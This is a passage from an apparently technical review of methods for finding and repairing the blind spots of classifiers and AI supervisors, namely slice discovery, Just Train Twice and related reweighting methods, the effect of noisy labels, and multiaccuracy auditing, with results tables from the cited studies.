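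There is no false discovery rate for COCO because networks trained on photographs also have natural blind spots that nobody has listed. A returned group that matches no planted region could still be a real blind spot.

All four methods did worse when a model had more blind spots, and on the synthetic images their false discovery rates also rose. More specific blind spots, such as "elephants with people" compared with "zebras", were also harder to find, although not for Spotlight on the synthetic images. Every method did poorly when a blind spot depended on whether the square was in the upper or lower half of the picture.

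Repairing only some of a model's blind spots can also do harm. Plumb and colleagues cite other researchers' experiments in which repairing one blind spot often made a model worse on others.

The settings mattered as well. The researchers tuned each method on 20 additional synthetic models whose blind spots they knew:

| Method and setting | Too low | Best | Too high |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotlight, minimum region size | 0.49 (at 0.5% of the data) | 0.88 (at 1% or 2%) | 0.48 (at 4%) |
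| Domino, error weight γ | 0.48 (at 5) | 0.72 (at 10) | 0.60 (at 20) |
| PlaneSpot, confidence weight w | 0.57 (at 0) | 0.95 (at 0.025) | 0.87 (at 0.1) |

Raising Spotlight's minimum size from 2% to 4% nearly halved its discovery rate. Someone looking for a real supervisor's unknown blind spots can't tune a method this way, because tuning requires already knowing what the blind spots are. The synthetic results describe well-tuned methods, so an untuned one could do much worse.

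Plumb and colleagues leave open whether planted blind spots resemble natural ones, since a whole region of training data is rarely mislabeled. This is a serious limitation for ordinary image models. It matters less for a student trained by a faulty supervisor, because the problem there is consistently wrong labels in one region. But a real supervisor will rarely be wrong on every case in a region, and the region may not be as neatly defined as a planted one.

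### Well-known biases as a test

A different approach uses datasets with known biases. In 2026, Konforti and colleagues compared CB-SLICE with older methods on four such datasets, each with two target groups. In Waterbirds, these are landbirds over water and waterbirds over land. In a set of celebrity photographs, where the model had to predict a person's sex, they are blond men and women with heavy makeup. The other two datasets target cats outdoors and dogs indoors, and two unusual pairs of handwritten digits.

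The table shows precision at 10 for an ordinary network. CB-SLICE can only analyze concept bottleneck models, so its row gives the range over two versions of such a model.

| Method | Waterbirds | Celebrities | Cats and dogs | Digit sums |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Domino | 0.53 | 0.61 | 0.75 | 0.44 |
| GEORGE | 0.34 | 0.55 | 0.64 | 0.33 |
| HiBug2 | 0.25 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| Spotlight | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.07 | 0.00 |
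| K-means, which ignores errors | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.12 | 0.05 |
| CB-SLICE (bottleneck models) | 0.78–0.83 | 0.84–0.92 | 0.82–0.91 | 0.95–1.00 |

The last row describes different models from the others, so CB-SLICE's large lead there is not a direct comparison of methods. When the researchers ran the older methods on the same bottleneck models, some came closer to CB-SLICE. Domino scored 0.62 to 0.72 on Waterbirds, and GEORGE scored 0.83 to 0.84 on cats and dogs, about level with CB-SLICE on one of the two versions. CB-SLICE kept a large lead on the digit sums.

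Precision at 10 can overstate how well a returned group matches the target group. The same comparison also measured the share of the whole returned group that comes from the target group. For Domino on Waterbirds with the ordinary network, this share was only 0.05. About half of the ten best-fitting images came from a target group, but hardly any of the rest did, so a person looking further down the list would mostly have seen unrelated birds. CB-SLICE reached 0.70 to 0.76 on Waterbirds. Konforti and colleagues suggest that CB-SLICE did well because it clusters only the errors, so correctly classified images can't dilute its groups. They acknowledge that the second measure may favor many small groups over a few large ones.

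Spotlight found 79% of SpotCheck's synthetic blind spots but almost none of these groups. Konforti and colleagues think this is because high loss alone does not separate different kinds of failure well enough. The severity of the blind spots may also matter. SpotCheck's models were wrong on nearly every image in a blind spot, whereas the bottleneck models in the CB-SLICE experiments classified about 80% of landbirds over water correctly, so a method that looks for a dense region of high loss has a much weaker signal to detect. The evaluations also differ in their measures and in how they choose settings. *HiBug2* says that the field has no standard evaluation and that studies often build their own datasets and make limited comparisons. A method's rank in one study is therefore weak evidence about how it would do on a new problem.

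All the scores in this comparison are for biases that researchers already knew about, and CB-SLICE's list of concepts included the causes of those biases. CB-SLICE also returned groups that matched no known bias, such as the misread 3s in the digit sums. Konforti and colleagues could judge these groups only by looking at examples, because they had no right answer to compare them with. The experiment therefore gives no success rate for unknown blind spots, which are the ones an auditor most needs to find.

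### What people conclude from the groups

A group returned by slice discovery is useful only if someone can work out what its members have in common and where the model fails. *Where Does My Model Underperform?* (Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues, 2023) tested this with 15 computer science students who had experience in machine learning or computer vision. The researchers trained a network to detect objects in COCO photographs and planted no blind spots, so all its errors were natural.

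The researchers chose five kinds of object: airplanes, trains, giraffes, skis and broccoli. For each kind, they took the four top-ranked groups from each of Domino and PlaneSpot, and added four random samples of the network's errors as a baseline. Three students saw each of the resulting 60 groups without knowing where it came from. For each group, a student looked at 20 images and wrote down a hypothesis, such as that the network does badly on broccoli on pizza. The student then marked which of the images fitted it.

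The researchers then looked for up to 40 images matching each hypothesis, whether or not the network had got them wrong. They counted a hypothesis as correct if the network's accuracy on these images was at least 20 percentage points lower than on that kind of object in general. They found enough images to test 136 of the 180 hypotheses.

| Source of the images | Correct hypotheses | Images that fitted the hypothesis, out of 20 |
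|---|---|---|
| Random errors | 35% | 8.8 |
| PlaneSpot | 49% | 12.8 |
| Domino | 73% | 12.9 |

People who looked at random errors formed correct hypotheses about a third of the time, which is more often than one might expect. Domino roughly doubled that share. Its advantage over random errors was statistically significant, but PlaneSpot's was not. PlaneSpot had done better than Domino in SpotCheck, which is another reason not to rely on a single ranking.

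These figures leave out 44 hypotheses for which the researchers found fewer than 15 matching images. Many probably described rare situations, so the study gives little information about small blind spots.

Johnson and colleagues also tested the common assumption that a group is trustworthy if most of its members fit one description. They found no such link, with a correlation of only 0.06 between the number of images that fit a hypothesis and whether the hypothesis was correct. When at least 15 of the 20 images fit, 60% of the hypotheses were correct, compared with 61% of all hypotheses based on Domino's or PlaneSpot's groups.

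The reason is that the programs select for errors, as in the zebra example in the previous section. Suppose 2,000 of the 10,000 answers in the worked example are about geography, and the supervisor is right on 98.4% of them, the same rate as elsewhere outside the blind spot. A program could collect 20 of the roughly 32 geography errors into a group that anyone would describe as "questions about geography", even though geography is not a blind spot.

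The three students also often disagreed about what a group had in common. All three gave equivalent hypotheses for only 25% of Domino's and PlaneSpot's groups, and all three gave different ones for 30%. Johnson and colleagues suggest that a team could use such disagreement to generate several hypotheses and test them all. But it also means that one person's description of a group is unreliable, even for everyday photographs. Finding what 20 long legal answers or computer programs have in common is probably harder still.

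### Text and language models

Nearly all the evidence so far comes from images. *BehaviorBox* (2025) notes that researchers had mostly tried these methods on image classification and a few narrow language tasks, such as judging the sentiment of a review. This is a problem for audits of AI judges and reward models, which mainly assess text.

Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right*, identified failures independently by using exam questions labeled by subject and school mathematics problems labeled by required skill. They counted a subject or skill as a known failure pattern if a model got at least a third of the questions in that category wrong. On the mathematics problems, GPT-4o had one such pattern, which covered 11% of its errors, and the older GPT-3.5 Turbo had five, which covered 38%.

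The researchers then hid the labels and tested whether four automatic methods could describe these patterns. One method, which prompted a language model to describe the failures, came close to recovering them. Another, which clustered embeddings and then had a language model describe each cluster, did not. A single prominent pattern was no easier to find than five. The tested models are now old, so their particular weaknesses matter little. The more lasting result is that clustering missed patterns that were in the data and that ordinary school categories could describe.

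*EvalTree* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to name the skill that each test question requires, arranges these skills in a tree from general to specific, and reports the branches where the tested model does badly. Checking whether it reports all of a model's weaknesses would require knowing them already, so the researchers invented test results for a hypothetical model with chosen weaknesses, much as SpotCheck plants blind spots. EvalTree did better than two earlier methods on mathematics problems and on real conversations with chatbots.

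They also ran a check that needs no list of true weaknesses. They generated new training data aimed at the weaknesses EvalTree had reported and measured how much the model improved. On the mathematics problems, accuracy rose 2.5 times as much as it did with data aimed at mathematics in general. This is good evidence that the reported weaknesses were real and useful to know about, although it can't show how many others the method missed.

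Checking a slice is easier once someone has named it. *What Is Wrong with My Model?* describes a tool that takes a phrase from the user, such as "Muslim", and has a language model mark the matching texts. Among 26 named slices from four datasets, the tool flagged all seven on which the tested models did significantly worse, with one false alarm. However, the names came from people who had already labeled the data.

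In *Active Slice Discovery in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Wald and colleagues (2025) tested a program that shows selected texts to an annotator, who confirms whether each belongs to the same slice. The program learns from the answers to recognize the remaining members. In a set of online comments, a few hundred answers were enough for slices such as comments about women or Christians. Slices based on readers' reactions, such as "disagree" and "sad", were harder, and results for some did not improve much with fewer than 1,000 answers. The best result for "disagree" was 85.8% accuracy after 250 answers, but this measures how well the program recognized members of a slice the researchers had defined in advance, not how often it discovers unknown slices. A supervisor's blind spot might be more like "disagree" than "comments about women", since it need not have any telltale words.

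A pattern can be easy to name and still be due to chance. *Measurement Under Selection* (Repantis, Gawde and Singh, 2026) audits Claude Haiku 4.5, a small language model from Anthropic, with a procedure called JANUS. For each property on a fixed list, such as whether a question is long, JANUS compares the model's error rates on questions with and without that property. It then shuffles each property's yes and no values among the questions to create decoys, which show how large a difference can arise by chance. JANUS reports a property only if its difference stands out from those of the decoys and is still at least 10 percentage points on a separate set of questions.

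The first test of JANUS used 160 questions about linked tables, some deliberately made harder. The model was wrong on 65% of the questions that required a long chain of lookups and 7.5% of the others. JANUS confirmed this pattern and four overlapping versions of it, along with a sixth pattern linked to fewer errors.

The results were different on two public benchmarks, MuSiQue, which tests reasoning over several passages, and LongBench v2, which tests reasoning over long documents. JANUS confirmed none of the 7 properties it tested on MuSiQue or the 41 it tested on LongBench v2, and standard statistical tests didn't confirm any either. SliceLine, an existing slice-finding program, returned groups with high error rates on both benchmarks.

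The model may still have had weak regions there, because the samples of 150 and 115 questions were too small to rule them out. In simulations with samples of these sizes, JANUS confirmed a true difference of 15 percentage points less than 10% of the time. The difference had to be about 36 points for the first benchmark and 46 for the second before JANUS confirmed it in about 80% of simulations.

Those simulations also assumed that the weak region covered half of the questions. Most blind spots are much smaller, and JANUS leaves out very small groups. On MuSiQue, for example, it dropped one property because only nine of the 150 questions lacked it. A sample of that size would include only four or five questions from a blind spot with 3% of the cases, like the one in the worked example, so JANUS would probably never test it.

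## Can a model's own early mistakes reveal the neglected groups?

Slice discovery produces groups that a person has to interpret and check. Another family of methods skips that step by training a model briefly, then training a second model with more weight on the training examples the first one got wrong. If neglected groups are overrepresented among those early mistakes, the second model should do better on them, even though nobody has identified the groups.

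### Just Train Twice

The best-known version comes from Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues (2021), in *Just Train Twice*, or JTT for short. It has four steps:

1. Train a first model in the ordinary way, but only for a limited number of steps, T.
2. Run it on the training data and collect the error set E, which contains every example it gets wrong.
3. Multiply the weight of each example in E by a factor λ, in practice by putting λ copies of it in the training data.
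4. Train a second model on the reweighted data and discard the first.

The second model minimizes

λ Σ_{i∈E} ℓᵢ + Σ_{i∉E} ℓᵢ

where ℓᵢ is its loss on example i. When λ is 1, this is ordinary training. T matters because a network that trains for too long can memorize the training data and leave the error set empty. On Waterbirds, JTT worked well when the first model stopped after 40 to 60 passes through the data, and worse when it stopped earlier or later.

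A small example shows how the weights can change what the second model learns. Suppose there are 10,000 pictures of landbirds and waterbirds, and the background matches the bird in all but 500. Suppose also that a model can follow only one of three rules: go by the background, by the reverse of the background, or by the bird's shape. Shape is hard to make out, so the shape rule is wrong on 10% of pictures of every kind.

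| Rule | Mistakes on the 9,500 matching pictures | Mistakes on the 500 others | Total at λ = 1 | Total at λ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Background | 0 | 500 | 500 | 5,000 |
| Shape | 950 | 50 | 1,000 | 1,450 |
| Reverse of background | 9,500 | 0 | 9,500 | 9,500 |

Ordinary training learns the background rule because it makes the fewest mistakes, so the error set is exactly the 500 mismatched pictures. When each of these pictures counts ten times, the shape rule has the lowest weighted total of mistakes, and the second model learns to use the bird's shape. Any λ between about 2 and 171 would have the same effect here.

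### Why the misleading feature has to come first

The method depends on the first model picking up the spurious feature before the right one. Nam, Cha and colleagues (2020), in *Learning from Failure*, tested when this happens. They assigned each handwritten digit a color, used it for 99% of that digit's images, and trained one network to recognize the digit and another to recognize the color. On test images where color and digit were unrelated, the digit network was right only 50% of the time, compared with 96% for a network trained on unbiased data. The color network was right almost 100% of the time, even though digit and color had predicted each other equally well in training.

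The researchers concluded that a correlation does harm only when the misleading feature is easier to learn than the intended one. In the harmful cases, the loss on examples that fit the correlation fell quickly to near zero, while the loss on the exceptions rose at first and then fell. JTT uses this gap. In the harmless cases, the two loss curves were almost indistinguishable.

A model may have a blind spot for long legal questions just because they are hard or rare, not because it learned a shortcut early. Its early mistakes would then include many other hard examples too.

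### Three related methods

An older approach minimizes the conditional value at risk, or CVaR, which is the average loss over the worst fraction α of the training examples. If α is close to the smallest neglected group's share of the examples, this average is at least about as high as the group's average loss, so lowering it protects the group even if no one knows which examples belong to it. CVaR training updates the set of worst examples as the model changes, whereas JTT fixes its error set once.

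On Waterbirds, CVaR's highest-loss set at times included as little as 20% of the worst group, while JTT's error set included almost 90% of it throughout. Liu and colleagues also found that JTT's worst-group accuracy was 77.1% when it recomputed its error set every 10 passes through the data and 88.6% when it did so every 50. They do not have a full explanation for this.

Learning from Failure, or LfF, trains two networks side by side. The first has a loss designed to make it more biased:

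(1 − p^q) / q

where p is the probability it gives to the labeled class and q is a setting between 0 and 1. Compared with the usual loss, this multiplies each example's influence on training by p^q. With q at 0.7, an example with p = 0.9 keeps 93% of its influence and one with p = 0.1 keeps 20%, so the network concentrates on what it already finds easy. The second network weights each example by the first network's loss divided by the sum of both networks' losses. If these losses are 3 and 1, the weight is 0.75.

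*Environment Inference for Invariant Learning* (2020), by Creager, Jacobsen and Zemel, infers groups more explicitly. Its method, EIIL, builds on invariant learning, which looks for features that predict the label equally well in every "environment", such as every hospital that supplied data. Without a list of environments, EIIL searches for the division of the training data on which a reference model violates this invariance most. If the reference model relies on the background, the division should roughly separate the pictures with matching backgrounds from the others. EIIL then trains a second model to be invariant across the inferred environments.

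### How much the second training helped

Liu and colleagues compared JTT with CVaR, LfF and group DRO. Group DRO, developed by Sagawa and colleagues, uses subgroup labels to minimize the worst group's loss directly. The comparison covered Waterbirds, the celebrity photographs and two text datasets. In MultiNLI, the task is to decide whether one sentence follows from another, and negation words are the misleading clue. In CivilComments, the task is to decide whether an online comment is toxic, and the misleading clue is the mention of a demographic group. The table shows worst-group accuracy.

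| Method | Waterbirds | Celebrities | MultiNLI | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 72.6% | 47.2% | 67.9% | 57.4% |
| CVaR | 75.9% | 64.4% | 68.0% | 60.5% |
| LfF | 78.0% | 77.2% | 70.2% | 58.8% |
| JTT | 86.7% | 81.1% | 72.6% | 69.3% |
| Group DRO (with subgroup labels) | 91.4% | 88.9% | 77.7% | 69.9% |

Across four datasets, JTT closed an average of 75% of the gap between ordinary training and group DRO, but it lowered average accuracy by about four points. The CivilComments result is less impressive than it looks, because simply balancing toxic and non-toxic comments did about as well as group DRO.

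All the methods in the table, including ordinary training, had their settings chosen with subgroup labels on a separate validation set. Using the labels this way can produce much of the improvement on the worst group by itself. *Group Robust Classification Without Any Group Information* (Tsirigotis, Monteiro and colleagues, 2023) lists a result by Bardenhagen and colleagues in which ordinary training, with its settings chosen this way, reached 86.7% accuracy on the worst group in Waterbirds, matching JTT without a second round of training.

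### Repairing a weakness without locating it

Because subgroup labels existed for the training data, Liu and colleagues could look at what the error sets contained.

| Dataset | Worst group's share of training data | Its share of the error set | Part of the group in the error set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 1.2% | 19.1% | 87.5% |
| Celebrities | 0.9% | 9.4% | 94.7% |
| MultiNLI | 1.0% | 2.2% | 67.1% |
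| CivilComments | 0.9% | 7.8% | 96.9% |

The error sets included most of the worst group, but also many other examples. On Waterbirds, the figures imply an error set of about 257 images, of which 49 were waterbirds over land. About half were waterbirds over water, where the background is not misleading, probably because waterbirds of any kind were rare in the training data. For the celebrity photographs, the error set would have held roughly 14,000 pictures, of which about one in eleven showed a blond man.

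This hardly matters for repair. Removing the waterbirds over water from the error set lowered worst-group accuracy from 86.7% to 80.7%. Replacing every image in the set with a random one from the same group changed worst-group accuracy by less than a point, so JTT needs roughly the right mix of groups, not particular examples. But a person who wants to locate the blind spot gets a large, mixed set of examples with no description. They would still have to cluster the examples or read through them, and would face all the difficulties described in the previous two sections. An improved second model doesn't help them either, because they can't tell where it improved without subgroup labels.

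### Choosing the settings without subgroup labels

JTT doesn't need subgroup labels for training, but someone has to choose T, λ and the usual training settings. Liu and colleagues tried choosing them by average accuracy instead of worst-group accuracy:

| Method | Waterbirds, tuned on worst group | Waterbirds, tuned on average | Celebrities, tuned on worst group | Celebrities, tuned on average |
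|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVaR | 75.9% | 62.0% | 64.4% | 36.1% |
| LfF | 78.0% | 44.1% | 77.2% | 24.4% |
| JTT | 86.7% | 62.5% | 81.1% | 40.6% |

With average tuning, JTT did only about as well as the ordinary training in Sagawa's original study, which reached 60.0% and 41.1%.

The validation set can be small. On Waterbirds, 119 images were enough, although halving that number lowered worst-group accuracy to 76.0%. But *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) attributes erratic results to validation sets with only two examples from each minority group. If the blind spot is unknown, nobody can label any examples of it for the validation set.

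*Change is Hard* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) tested the fully unlabeled case on a larger scale. Its benchmark, SubpopBench, compares 20 methods on 12 datasets of images, text and medical records. With no subgroup labels for training or tuning, ordinary training had an average worst-group accuracy of 59.9%. JTT reached 60.1%, CVaR 57.8% and LfF 52.9%. JTT's effect varied widely between datasets. It raised worst-group accuracy from 41.7% to 60.4% on a set of chest X-rays, but lowered it from 63.2% to 51.0% on online comments. Simply giving each class equal total weight averaged 63.6%.

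In the benchmark, worst-class accuracy, which needs only ordinary labels, was also a partial substitute for subgroup labels. Using it to choose when to stop training gave results 1.8 points below a perfect choice on average, while using overall accuracy gave results 15.0 points below. Later work such as *Improving Group Robustness on Spurious Correlation via Evidential Alignment* (2025) has used worst-class accuracy where subgroup labels are missing. The measure works best when the neglected group makes up much of a weak class. A blind spot of 300 answers in a class of 5,000 can lower that class's accuracy by at most six points, and a blind spot spread over several classes may barely change the accuracy of any of them.

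The gains also depended on the type of problem. Existing methods helped with spurious correlations and rare classes. They did little when one kind of example was merely rare, and did worse than ordinary training when the test data contained kinds of examples missing from the training data. An unknown blind spot could easily be either of the last two types.

Tsirigotis and colleagues replace the subgroup labels with a biased model's predictions. They first train a network on the images without any labels, then add a linear classifier, which tends to rely on the easy, misleading feature. They group the validation data by true label and by this classifier's prediction, so waterbirds it classifies as landbirds form one group. They then look for settings that make the final model do well on every group. The classifier's predictions also guide the final model's training. This method, uLA, reached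 86.1% on the worst group in Waterbirds and 86.5% on the celebrity photographs.

They then trained a network to classify the shape of an object held by a robot arm, with each shape appearing in only two of the possible colors. When tested on all combinations of shape and color, JTT was right 31.9% of the time, the same as ordinary training, because its error set can't include combinations missing from the training data. uLA reached 59.6%, which the researchers attribute to its initial training without labels.

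Work from 2026 has further narrowed the gap between methods with and without subgroup labels on the standard benchmarks. Kumar (2026), in *Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence*, avoids choosing T by training the first model to the end. By then the model fits nearly all the training examples, but it fits the exceptions one by one, so a small fixed disturbance of the input changes its predictions on them far more often. Rebalancing the data with this signal raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 57.3% to 80.8%, compared with 85.8% when Kumar used the true subgroup labels. A comparison in *SAGE* (2026) lists 88.7% for DISC, which doesn't use subgroup labels, and 89.9% for group DRO, which uses them. *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification* (2026) tunes its settings on the worst of the groups it infers.

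These results show that subgroup labels are not always necessary, although they again come from datasets whose misleading features were already known.

### Why the data alone cannot settle it

*ZIN* (Lin, Tan and colleagues, 2022) proves that no method can infer the right groups from examples and labels alone without a further assumption. Its example dataset has two features, shape and color, each with two values, and a label that is 0 or 1. The data come from two equally large environments, but nobody has recorded which environment each example came from.

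In the first version of the story, shape is the real cause. The label matches the shape 75% of the time in both environments, while color matches the label 80% of the time in one and 90% in the other. In the second version, color is the real cause. The label matches the color 85% of the time everywhere, while shape matches the label 80% of the time in one environment and 70% in the other. After mixing, both versions produce the same data:

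| What matches the label | Share of examples |
|---|---|
| Shape and color | 63.75% |
| Color only | 21.25% |
| Shape only | 11.25% |
| Neither | 3.75% |

A program given only these data must return the same answer in both cases, so it is wrong in at least one. Lin and colleagues prove that for any such dataset, another process could have produced the same data with different features as the real cause.

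They then built both versions with handwritten digits and tested existing methods on new images in which the spurious feature usually pointed the wrong way:

| Method | Accuracy when shape is the cause | Accuracy when color is the cause |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 14.5% | 80.1% |
| LfF | 21.2% | 74.2% |
| EIIL | 67.2% | 17.8% |
| Invariant learning with known environments | 66.4% | 84.7% |

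EIIL assumes that the easily learned feature is spurious, and it succeeds or fails depending on whether that is true. The theorem is therefore compatible with JTT's good results on Waterbirds, where the easy feature is misleading. But someone with an unknown blind spot can't check this assumption from the data.

The ZIN method avoids the problem by inferring the environments from an additional variable recorded for each example, such as the time or place of a photograph. The variable must meet two conditions. First, it must provide no further information about the label once the true causes are known. Second, for every spurious feature, it must allow the data to be divided so that the feature's link to the label differs between the resulting groups. Under some technical assumptions, Lin and colleagues prove that these conditions are necessary and sufficient for ZIN to work.

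In one test, a network had to detect smiles in the celebrity photographs, with gender as the misleading feature. Ordinary training reached 47.6% in the worst test condition. ZIN did no better than that with one annotation, whether the person looked young, but reached 63.5% with four annotations and 67.3% with seven. Invariant learning given gender labels reached 75.0%. Easily collected annotations can therefore replace some of the missing subgroup labels, but someone has to judge whether they meet the conditions.

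### When the labels are wrong

JTT assumes that the labels are correct. If a label is wrong, the first model's prediction may be correct, but the example still enters the error set.

Suppose someone flips 10% of the labels in the bird example at random. This mislabels 950 matching pictures and 50 mismatched ones. The background rule still agrees with most of the labels, so the first model learns it. Its error set now has 1,400 pictures, of which 950 are ordinary but mislabeled and 450 are rare and correctly labeled.

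| Rule | Disagreements with labels outside the error set | Disagreements inside it | Total at λ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Background | 0 | 1,400 | 14,000 |
| Shape | 900 | 900 | 9,900 |
| Reverse of background | 8,600 | 0 | 8,600 |

The rule that predicts the opposite of what the background suggests now wins, and it is wrong on 95% of the pictures. The shape rule would win only for λ between about 2 and 8.5, a far narrower range than before.

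Something similar happened with real networks. Oh, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Improving group robustness under noisy labels using predictive uncertainty*, flipped labels at random and measured worst-group accuracy:

| Dataset and method | No flips | 10% | 20% | 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, ordinary training | 68.7% | 64.8% | 64.9% | 62.9% |
| Waterbirds, JTT | 84.6% | 56.5% | 6.0% | 2.7% |
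| Waterbirds, END | 82.8% | 84.2% | 83.2% | 81.8% |
| Celebrities, ordinary training | 48.7% | 47.7% | 48.0% | 48.5% |
| Celebrities, JTT | 82.2% | 74.8% | 24.5% | 15.1% |
| Celebrities, END | 82.6% | 79.7% | 81.1% | 77.8% |

With 20% of the labels flipped, JTT's average accuracy on Waterbirds was 13.5%, far below the 50% expected from guessing. The second model had apparently learned nearly the opposite of the right answers. Oh and colleagues followed JTT's original setup, so a smaller λ might have reduced the drop in accuracy.

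LfF is also vulnerable to mislabeled examples. In *Look Beyond Bias with Entropic Adversarial Data Augmentation* (2023), replacing 1% of the labels on colored digits with random ones made LfF's training collapse, but not that of the other methods tested. The dataset was an extreme case because all images of a given digit had the same color. The only exceptions to that pattern were therefore mislabeled images, and LfF is designed to concentrate on exceptions.

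END, the method of Oh and colleagues, selects examples by the first model's uncertainty, which doesn't depend on the given label. A landbird over land looks like a clear case even if it is mislabeled as a waterbird, so END leaves it out. A landbird over water gives conflicting clues, which tend to make the model uncertain. This only works if the first model doesn't memorize wrong labels or become overconfident, so its training includes safeguards against both.

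In *Denoising after Entropy-based Debiasing*, Ahn and Yun (2022) found that cleaning the labels first can backfire. Most cleaning methods treat examples that are hard to learn as probably mislabeled. In their tests, these methods removed almost all the wrong labels, but also many of the rare, correct examples needed for the repair. Ahn and Yun therefore gave more weight to examples on which a biased model was uncertain, and then applied a method that resists wrong labels. On colored digits with 10% noisy labels, accuracy rose from 39% to 92%.

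As another remedy, Stromberg, Ayyagari and colleagues (2024) replace each label with the majority label among the example's nearest neighbors in an embedding (*Label Noise Robustness for Domain-Agnostic Fair Corrections via Nearest Neighbors Label Spreading*). They also explain that making only the first model robust to noise doesn't help, because its predictions then disagree with the wrong labels, which puts the mislabeled examples in the error set.

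A small trusted set can also help. *Group-robust Sample Reweighting for Subpopulation Shifts via Influence Functions* (2025) weights training examples by their effect on performance on a small set with clean class and subgroup labels. Flipping up to 40% of the labels in the data being weighted hardly lowered worst-group accuracy, because mislabeled minority examples received weights close to zero.

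The errors added in all these tests were random, but a supervisor's blind spot is systematic. Stromberg and colleagues note that voting among neighbors can fail in a small cluster with unusually many wrong labels, and a blind spot is such a cluster. In the first section's worked example, 240 of the 300 labels in the region are wrong, so a vote would probably keep most of the wrong labels and overturn many of the 60 correct ones.

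Reweighting could make such a blind spot worse. Suppose a first student learned to judge those 10,000 answers correctly before it began to copy the supervisor's errors. Its error set would be the 400 answers the supervisor mislabeled, and 240 of them would come from a region with only 3% of the answers, which would be a strong clue to the blind spot's location. But JTT would increase the weight of those 240 wrong labels and so push the second student toward the supervisor's mistake.

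## Can an auditor guarantee that no large region is wrong?

If a clustering program finds nothing suspicious, the supervisor may be sound, or the program may have missed the blind spot. Training twice leaves a similar doubt, because it can change a model's behavior in a region without revealing which region. An audit for multiaccuracy can support a more definite conclusion. The developer chooses a family of regions and a tolerance in advance, and a supervisor that passes has no large average bias in any large region of that family.

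### The definition

Let f(x) be the supervisor's verdict on example x, and let y be the correct label, where 1 means "correct answer" and 0 means "incorrect answer". The residual is f(x) − y, which is +1 for a wrongful approval, −1 for a wrongful rejection and 0 for a correct verdict. If the supervisor gives a probability instead of a verdict, the residual can be any value from −1 to 1.

Let C be a family of functions, each of which assigns every example a number between −1 and 1. The supervisor is multiaccurate if, for every function c in C,

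|E[c(x)(f(x) − y)]| ≤ α

where E is the average over all cases and α is the tolerance. In other words, no function in the family correlates with the supervisor's errors by more than α.

A region S belongs to the family if C contains its indicator, the function that is 1 inside S and 0 outside. For an indicator, the average is a product of two factors:

E[c(x)(f(x) − y)] = P(S) × (average of f(x) − y inside S)

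Here P(S) is the share of all cases that lie in S. Dividing by P(S) gives a bound for every region in the family:

|average bias in S| ≤ α / P(S)

In the first section's worked example, the blind spot holds 3% of the answers, and the supervisor is wrong on 80% of those. If all these errors are wrongful approvals, the average bias in the region is 0.8, and the number to compare with α is 0.03 × 0.8 = 0.024.

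| Tolerance α | Does the audit catch this blind spot? | Average bias that a region with 3% of cases could still have |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | no | any (the bound is 1.67, and a bias cannot exceed 1) |
| 0.01 | yes | up to 0.33 |
| 0.003 | yes | up to 0.10 |

The guarantee is relative to the family C, so it may not cover a region outside C. It also applies only to the kind of data the audit sampled and to the labels y. If y comes from the supervisor itself, the audit measures agreement with the supervisor, not accuracy. Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues (2017) introduced this property and a stronger version in *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* as protections against discrimination, but they state that neither addresses unfairness already in the data.

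A developer can't avoid choosing C by including every possible region. *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering* (Kearns, Neel and colleagues, 2017) points out that any imperfect classifier looks unfair to the group made up of exactly the people it misclassifies. But a short list of single properties is too narrow. The paper gives the example of a population evenly divided by race and gender, and a classifier that approves only black men and white women. It approves half of all men, half of all women and half of each race, so the unfairness appears only when someone checks combinations of race and gender. A practical C lies between these extremes and might contain all combinations of up to four properties, all small decision trees, or all linear functions of an embedding.

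### Auditing and correcting a model

Such families can contain millions of functions or infinitely many, so checking each one separately is slow or impossible. Kim, Ghorbani and Zou (2018), in *Multiaccuracy*, train a simple model to search the family instead. This model is the auditor, and it learns to predict the residuals. Their algorithm, Multiaccuracy Boost, needs the original model's outputs and a fairly small set of trusted labels, but no access to the model's internals:

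1. Divide the cases into those the original model scores above 1/2 and those it scores at or below 1/2. Keep the undivided set as well.
2. Take a fresh sample with trusted labels and compute the current model's residuals.
3. Fit the auditor to the residuals three times, once on each part and once on the whole set. Each fit gives a function h(x), which is positive where the model's scores seem too high and negative where they seem too low.
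4. For each fit, compute the average of h(x)(f(x) − y), and pick the largest of the three.
5. If it is at most α, stop and return the current model.
6. Otherwise, correct the model on the chosen part by multiplying its score by e^(−ηh(x)) and rescaling, where η sets the size of the correction. Then return to step 2.

The researchers prove that the loop ends after a number of rounds proportional to the original model's loss divided by α². They also prove a "do no harm" bound, under which the final error rate in any region the auditor can check is at most three times the original rate plus a margin that shrinks with α. For a human supervisor, the corrections would apply to the recorded verdicts before a student trains on them.

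Kim and colleagues tested the algorithm on four datasets. The auditor received no column for the attributes that define the groups below, although gender was the label to predict in the two face tasks.

| Task | Group | Group's error rate | Overall error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender from faces (LFW+a) | Black women | 20.4% to 8.2% | 5.4% to 4.1% |
| Gender from faces (PPB) | Dark-skinned women | 39.8% to 12.5% | 9.9% to 3.9% |
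| Income above $50,000 | Men | 24.2% to 18.3% | 19.3% to 14.7% |
| Simulated disease | Older women | 36.8% to 26.5% | 18.9% to 16.0% |

The PPB result took only 855 audited photographs, but the test set was also small. The percentages imply that it had 88 dark-skinned women and that errors on them fell from 35 to 11. Retraining the network's last two layers on the same photographs lowered their error rate further, to 6.8%, but it requires access to the network. On LFW+a, the auditor's corrections worked better for black women than retraining, which left an error rate of 11.6%.

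On LFW+a, the error rate rose from 0.7% to 3.2% for men, a group the model had handled well. This happened even though the researchers describe their "do no harm" bound as very pessimistic and don't expect errors to increase at all.

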